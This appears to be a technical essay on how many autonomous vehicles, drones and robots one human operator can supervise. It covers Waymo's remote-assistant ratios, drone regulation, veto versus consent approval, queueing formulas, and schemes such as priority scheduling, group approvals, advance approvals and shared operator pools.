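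Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers.

### How many cars each remote assistant covers

In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants on duty. These published totals give a ratio of roughly 43 cars per assistant, but some of the cars would have been parked or charging at any moment, and some of the assistants belonged to a team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential and declined to give it to San Francisco's supervisors.

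The figure is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. The same 70 assistants would each have about 57 to 64 cars, but Waymo has probably hired more since February.

When a car asks a question, the software sends it to any free assistant, who answers within seconds and returns to the pool, so no assistant has a fixed set of 43 cars. The questions range from whether a car is clean to how it could get around an obstacle. Nobody watches the cars continuously, and a car can reject the advice.

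Other companies give their remote staff different jobs. The table summarises the descriptions in their letters to Senator Markey.

| Company | What the remote operator does |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions and suggests paths |
| Zoox | Monitors the fleet, and assesses a scene or suggests a path on request |
| Nuro | Gives limited, structured input in unusual situations |
| Motional | Approves the plan a car proposes, or suggests another |
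| May Mobility | Suggests or approves choices outside a car's pre-approved behaviour |
| Tesla | Answers requests, can change a car's path, and can drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Aurora (trucks) | Gives information or advice |

Motional and May Mobility come closest to management by consent, because the car proposes a plan and a person approves it. These plans cover manoeuvres, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area, rather than changes of goal. Even after approval, the car won't carry out a plan that it assesses as unsafe.

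That safeguard can fail. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out the cars' neglect time, which they need to calculate a fan-out to compare with the 43 cars per assistant. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so its 70 assistants can spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride, including idle time. In March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for legislation that would include reporting requirements for remote assistance.

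### Drones and exploration robots

Drone operators usually have far fewer vehicles, partly because of the law. A US rule, 14 CFR 107.35, bars one person from operating several small drones at once without a waiver. Regulators are preparing a separate rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to make these flights routine for work such as deliveries and inspections. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

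Regulators have little evidence to draw on. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a review funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covered about 100 papers on one person supervising several drones. Most were simulations with human participants, with groups of two to twenty vehicles. The reviewers found no field studies in which people flew the kind of missions companies have in mind.

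The same project described two scenarios. In one, a supervisor in a climate-controlled room oversees up to 100 delivery drones, each with an independent task. In the other, a supervisor in rough terrain oversees up to 11 drones that must coordinate to light controlled fires along a ridge. Both team sizes were assumed for the analysis, and nobody had shown that one person could handle either team.

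The delivery scenario assumes predictable weather and reliable communication, which rules out two of the most likely reasons for 100 drones to need help at once. The project also wrote 38 variations in which something unexpected happens. The drones' tasks are independent because no drone needs another to finish its delivery, but their requests for help would not be independent if a storm reached all of them.

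According to Aerospace America, NASA researchers studied smaller teams. They flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring one, then ran simulations in which each supervisor had several aircraft. The participants said they could deal with only one problem at a time and would need automation to handle routine work. When shown still images of a ten-aircraft display, they worried about the amount of information on it. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

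The conclusion about ten aircraft came from people's reactions to pictures, not from their performance with ten aircraft. The evidence therefore doesn't support one consultant's view that it is the first practical indication of a limit, at about four aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, each team could have only one person supervising its robots while they searched tunnels, caves and underground city spaces for objects such as backpacks. A typical team sent in several ground robots and drones. Radio contact was poor, so the robots often had to choose where to explore next without asking, which is partly why one person could supervise them all. The supervisor guided the robots that were in contact and checked their possible finds before reporting them to the judges.

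### Why these ratios can't be compared directly

Supervising 43 robotaxis takes up an operator's attention differently from supervising the four aircraft in NASA's study, so the ratios don't show that robotaxis are ten times as easy to supervise. Monitoring takes time for every vehicle even when nothing goes wrong, whereas answering queries takes time only when a vehicle sends one. Approving goals also takes time only on request, but each decision may require the operator to think about the mission and the other robots.

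The next table shows how much this matters. It uses invented times and assumes that the operator is busy 70% of the time, or 2,520 seconds per hour.

| The operator's job | Attention per vehicle per hour (s) | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each vehicle for 10 s every minute | 600 | 4 |
| Answer a 10-second query from each vehicle twice an hour | 20 | 126 |
| Approve a 20-second goal request from each vehicle every five minutes | 240 | 10 |

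One operator could therefore supervise 4, 10 or 126 vehicles with the same workload. If each of the 126 vehicles that ask simple questions also requested a goal change every five minutes, it would need 260 seconds of attention an hour, and the operator could supervise only nine.

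## Ways to reduce the approval load

A designer who wants a bigger team than that can reduce the number of requests that need an answer, make each one quicker to answer, change the order in which the operator answers them, or hire more operators. Most of these methods work partly by having a person review some of the goals less closely.

### A veto instead of consent

Under management by exception, robots propose as many goals as before, but the operator has to answer only the bad ones.

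Experiments give little support to the idea that management by exception lets one person supervise more vehicles. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. According to the summary by Mitchell and colleagues, performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of aircraft rose. Consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, although people didn't always report a lighter workload.

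Ruff and others later compared only consent and exception, with two or four aircraft, and at first found no significant difference in performance or workload, probably because people rarely let the veto timer run out. When the software announced an action, they carried it out themselves, so exception worked like consent with a deadline. A follow-up used four aircraft and varied the time limit. The two rules again produced equal performance, but shorter limits raised the workload under exception and made performance worse.

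Cummings and Mitchell object that these studies applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission all at once, so nobody can tell which of the three a veto helps. In their own experiment, they varied only the mission level. The veto did best, though waiting still reduced its predicted capacity by 36%. It also didn't free up operators' attention: they answered headquarters' questions about as slowly as people who fired every weapon by hand. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators had to work to keep track of actions they no longer carried out themselves.

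Checking a proposal takes as long under a veto as under consent, so an operator who checks everything saves only the one-second click. Saving more time requires leaving some proposals unchecked. Suppose twelve robots each propose a goal every five minutes, the operator spends 20 seconds on each proposal in order of arrival, and a robot changes its goal after 60 seconds if the operator has not responded. By the open-queue formula, 55% of the goal changes take effect before the operator finishes checking them. Whether this happens depends on how busy the operator is, regardless of how risky the new goal is.

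An operator can call back a drone that has followed a tractor for two minutes, so a late veto still does some good there, but it does none with weapons. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Patriot missile system, which crews often run in a veto mode. During the war in Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

### Choosing which robot gets attention

Sorting the queue leaves the operator with just as much work, but it can shorten the robots' waits. The simplest rule is to take the quickest request first. In an open queue with two kinds of request, let *W*₀ be the average time until the operator finishes whatever is in hand, *u* the operator's utilisation and *u*₁ the part of it that comes from the quick requests. Then:

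wait for quick requests = *W*₀ / (1 − *u*₁)

wait for slow requests = *W*₀ / [(1 − *u*₁) × (1 − *u*)]

Suppose twelve robots keep their operator busy 80% of the time, and nine requests in ten take 10 seconds to answer while the rest take 110. Then *W*₀ is 26 seconds and *u*₁ is 0.36. The times in the table include both the wait and the answering time. The last row is for software that mistakes one request in five for the other kind.

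| Order of service | Mean response, all requests (s) | Quick requests (s) | Slow requests (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 150 | 140 | 240 |
| Quickest first | 77 | 51 | 313 |
| Quickest first, one label in five wrong | 105 | 85 | 285 |

The average response time halves, and even the error-prone version keeps about 60% of the gain. But slow requests take over a minute longer than before, and these are likely to include the goal changes the approval rule was created for. If a vehicle is about to drive out of sight, the drone's proposal to follow it may expire while the operator confirms trivial detours.

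*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations of robots surveying an area. The robots covered ground much faster when the human's tasks were ordered to let robots resume work sooner, rather than first come, first served. The ordering rule also changed the largest team one person could manage.

The gain is less clear with real operators. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared an open list, from which operators chose requests, with a first-come queue and a quickest-first queue. Operators missed the fewest victims with the first-come queue and the most with the open list. On every other measure, quickest-first was statistically indistinguishable from the best arrangement, even though it ignores how much each request matters. Each of the other two came last on at least one measure.

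#### Learning the operator's priorities

A better rule would reflect what the operator considers urgent. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, try to learn this from the operator's own choices. The operator first manages four robots, few enough to watch all at once, and the software records which one they choose to control at each moment. It then fits a score φ to the state *s* of each robot, on the assumption that the operator picks robot *i* with probability:

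P(*i*) = exp(φ(*s*ᵢ)) / Σ exp(φ(*s*ⱼ)), summed over all the robots *j*

A robot that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to get attention. With twelve robots, the software calculates every robot's score and switches the operator to the robot with the highest one.

The formula treats each choice as a comparison between robots. A simpler method would label the chosen robot "needs help" and the others "doesn't need help", which is wrong whenever two robots are in trouble and the operator can help only one. In a simulation with known preferences, the comparison method made the correct choice 79% of the time and the simpler method 32%. Twelve people then managed twelve simulated robots in a video-game maze with hazards and health packs, and did significantly better with the software's choices than with their own.

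The robots in this test needed somebody to steer them rather than judge a goal. The method also scores each robot separately, so if three drones ask to follow the same vehicle, approving the first request doesn't lower the scores of the other two. A model trained on a hurried operator's decisions would also learn that operator's bad priorities.

#### Sharing people across a fleet

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extend the problem to several people and many robots, which learn from each intervention. The software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no help. A minimum stay stops people from bouncing between robots. The researchers judge each rule by its return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots this is:

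return = (*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total time people spend helping)

Their best rule puts robots that are already stuck first, then those whose software is uncertain what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. With 100 simulated robots, it achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. They also ran a block-pushing task with four real robot arms and two remote helpers.

At the start of a run, the same rule leaves stuck robots idle because people are more useful teaching the others. This makes sense for a fleet in training, but it could also leave a robot with a blocking request idle. Ranking by uncertainty has another weakness for approvals, since a drone that classifies a shadow as a person with high confidence will rank low even though its proposal most needs checking.

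#### When the scheduler is wrong

A wrong priority does more harm when the operator sees only one request at a time, because an operator with the whole list on screen can notice that the third request is urgent. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared these two arrangements under imperfect automation in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*. In a later analysis, *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) inferred operators' states of mind from their behaviour and found fundamental differences between types of queue and between levels of reliability. Tests with a scheduler that never errs may therefore be a poor guide to how people will work with one that does.

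In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues had good reason to want a scheduler, because most people had managed eight robots poorly. In a version of the maze test that Crandall and Cummings used, sixteen people had again scored best with four to six robots. With eight, they could have parked two and done as well as with six, but only three people did. The others sent too many robots into the maze early and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

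The researchers simulated what would have happened if operators had served the robots in a different order, and worked out a preferred order for each minute of the mission. After testing this advice with a second group, they concluded that operators should treat it as guidance rather than as orders, because small changes in the situation could make the model's recommendations wrong.

In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues re-examined experiments in which people were guided towards a demonstrably better way of choosing robots but performed no better. They had earlier suspected that people lose something when software switches them to the next robot instead of letting them choose it. An operator who chooses a robot has usually begun thinking about it already.

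### One approval for a group

Suppose smoke covers the area that eight drones are surveying. If each drone asks separately to search the next valley, the operator spends 160 seconds making the same decision eight times. A single request from the whole team might take 40 seconds, since there is more to consider, or 5 seconds per drone. If all the example robot's requests came in groups like this, A would fall from 20 seconds to 5, and fan-out would rise from 6.4 to 8.7.

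*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains why it helps to command robots as a group. An operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, and can grow faster when they must coordinate. For instance, when two vehicles push a box by its corners, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. A group command avoids this switching if software takes over the coordination.

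In one system from a DARPA programme, the operator chooses a tactic for a swarm, and the software turns it into behaviours for individual vehicles. At a military exercise in November 2021, one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles this way. An earlier project needed two people for 50 aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study from the same programme that estimated when a swarm's supervisor was overloaded and when they had too little to do.

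The person with 174 vehicles was giving orders, though, and it is easier to give orders to a whole group than to judge its proposals. An operator who orders a swarm to surround a building already knows the reason, but has to find it out if the swarm proposes the move. Each vehicle may also have a different view of the building.

A group request also hides the exceptions. One of the eight drones may be a minute away from photographing the only bridge, and another may not have enough battery to reach the next valley. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of being an exception, 34% of group requests would be wrong for at least one of the eight (1 − 0.95⁸). The software could list drones whose situation differs from the rest, but only in ways its designers anticipated.

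Separate requests give the operator several chances to notice a mistake that affects the whole team. An operator who mistakes morning mist for smoke might realise the error when the third drone asks and its picture shows a clear patch. If one request covers all eight drones, they have all left before the operator sees that picture. Grouping requests therefore suits goals that depend on something the whole team shares, such as the weather, better than goals that depend on each robot's own position or fuel.

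### Approval in advance

The operator can also approve a class of goal changes before any robot proposes one. The contracts that Taylor and colleagues describe for fast-jet pilots work this way. So does Waymo's software change for dark traffic signals, although that change covers a manoeuvre rather than a goal.

If half of the example robot's requests no longer need an answer, A falls from 20 seconds to 10:

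fan-out = 1 + 270 / (30 + 10) = 7.75

That is up from 6.4. The effect on waiting is larger. If eight robots stop for routine attention and a request together, cutting ten seconds of work from each stop reduces the operator's utilisation from 91% to 84% and the mean response time from 169 seconds to 113, so each robot returns to work 56 seconds sooner on average.

The calculation assumes that the approved half is of average difficulty. Suppose instead that half the requests take 8 seconds each and the other half 32.

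| What the operator approves in advance | A (s) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 6.4 |
| The easy half | 16 | 6.9 |
| A typical half | 10 | 7.75 |
| The hard half | 4 | 8.9 |
| Everything | 0 | 10 |

Easy requests are the safest to approve in advance, but doing so saves the operator the least time. Hard requests take longer because they need judgement, so an operator under pressure to run more robots will be tempted to approve those in advance.

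The choice of which class of proposals to approve in advance affects safety even more than it affects fan-out. The careful operator in the earlier example missed 2 of the 10 wrong goals in every 100 proposals. If that operator approves half the proposals in advance and the wrong goals are spread evenly, 5 get through unseen and the operator misses 1 of the other 5, so the total triples to 6. If only 1 of the 10 wrong goals falls in the approved class, the total is about 2.8, with the same saving in attention.

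A veto can leave as many goals unchecked as advance approval does, but advance approval lets the operator choose which ones, and do so before the mission, with time to think. However, the decision may be out of date when a robot relies on it. For example, a standing permission to fly home if the battery is low stops being sensible once smoke reaches the landing site.

Limiting the permission can help with this. It might lapse after an hour, apply only inside the search area, or cover only the first three drones that use it in any ten-minute period. The last limit would add almost no requests on a normal day. But if something went wrong across the whole fleet, the fourth drone would have to ask, and the operator would learn that three others had already turned for home.

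The remaining requests will be harder on average, as they were in Yan's experiment. If a designer expects each request to take 20 seconds before the change, the remaining ones will probably take longer, which reduces the saving.

### Several operators and one queue

If two operators have twelve robots each, one operator will sometimes have five requests waiting while the other has none. If they share one queue of 24 robots, nobody sits idle while a request waits. In the open queue, with answering time *c* and utilisation *u*, the mean response times are:

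separate queues: *R* = *c* / (1 − *u*)

two operators sharing: *R* = *c* / (1 − *u*²)

Since 1 − *u*² equals (1 − *u*)(1 + *u*), sharing divides the response time by 1 + *u*. At 80% utilisation, with 20-second answers, the response time falls from 100 seconds to 56. Each operator's workload stays the same, and each additional operator in the pool shortens the waits further.

This assumes that any operator can answer any robot equally quickly. But an operator who has never dealt with a particular drone has to find out where it is, what it was doing and why. Suppose this takes 4 extra seconds whenever the drone's previous request went to someone else. That happens half the time with two operators and 90% of the time with ten.

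| Operators | Robots | Separate queues (s) | Shared queue, no handover cost (s) | Shared queue, 4 s extra for an unfamiliar robot (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 100 | 56 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 100 | 35 | 83 |
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 24 | 58 |

For two operators, 4 extra seconds of handover cancel almost the whole benefit of sharing a queue. With 6 extra seconds, the response time rises to 150 seconds, 50% longer than with separate queues. The handover has this effect, though it is short compared with a 100-second wait, because it adds work for people who are already busy 80% of the time. Large pools can absorb the extra time more easily.

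Waymo can send a car's question to any free assistant because judging whether a junction is clear takes little background. But a drone that proposes to abandon a survey needs an answer from someone who knows what the survey was for. One compromise is to send each request to the operator who last dealt with that robot, and to pass it on only when they are busy and someone else is free.

#### Pairs of operators with spare capacity

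Whetten and colleagues tested the effect of sharing robots. Forty-eight people, 16 alone and 32 in pairs, searched buildings for bombs with six robots. Half of the individuals and pairs also had eight mine-sweeping robots. Members of a pair saw the same map, could command any robot, and could talk only through a chat window.

People in pairs each kept over 35% fewer robots busy than people who worked alone. In the bombs-only version, people in pairs averaged 2.19 robots each, compared with 3.47 for people working alone. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because each pair shared six robots and so could not have averaged more than three each. But a similar drop occurred with fourteen robots, which were more than enough for two people.

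The second person added little to the search for mines, as pairs found 30.5 on average and individuals found 28. Whetten and colleagues explain that most mines lay near the doors, so the remaining ones were harder to find and mattered less. But the pairs had more attention to spare. Compared with individuals, each member of a pair answered 42% more of the questions that a "commander" kept sending and reported 27% less time pressure.

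Fan-out doesn't measure this kind of spare attention, so it would show only that the pairs did worse. Spare attention could help with approval requests, because an operator who isn't at the limit can handle a sudden burst of requests or spend longer on a doubtful goal. In a follow-up simulation, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams running at or near their maximum. The simulation assumed the same perfect timing as the fan-out formula, so this result is at most suggestive.

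A fully shared queue, which hands requests to whoever is free, also makes it harder for an operator to get to know one kind of robot by handling it regularly. The pairs in which one person took charge of the mine-sweepers found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. Some of that may be an artefact, since a pair that barely used the mine-sweepers would show little specialisation and find few mines.

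Sharing also lets two people give one robot contradictory orders. In the experiment, the robot obeyed whichever command came last. With approvals, one operator might reject a drone's proposal to follow a vehicle while a colleague approves the same proposal from another drone. Locking each request to one operator prevents two answers to it, but catching conflicts between requests requires either software that compares them or operators who talk to each other. Talking uses up some of the time that sharing saved.

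In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2009) asked whether a team achieves as much as its members would separately. They built a queueing simulation of three operators and compared it with real three-person teams, varying how the team divided its work and how often new events arrived. The simulation reproduced the results in all four conditions, though they wanted more data before trusting it to predict new ones. A designer could use a model like this to compare a shared queue with separate ones, if someone has first measured how long an operator takes to understand a robot that a colleague was handling.
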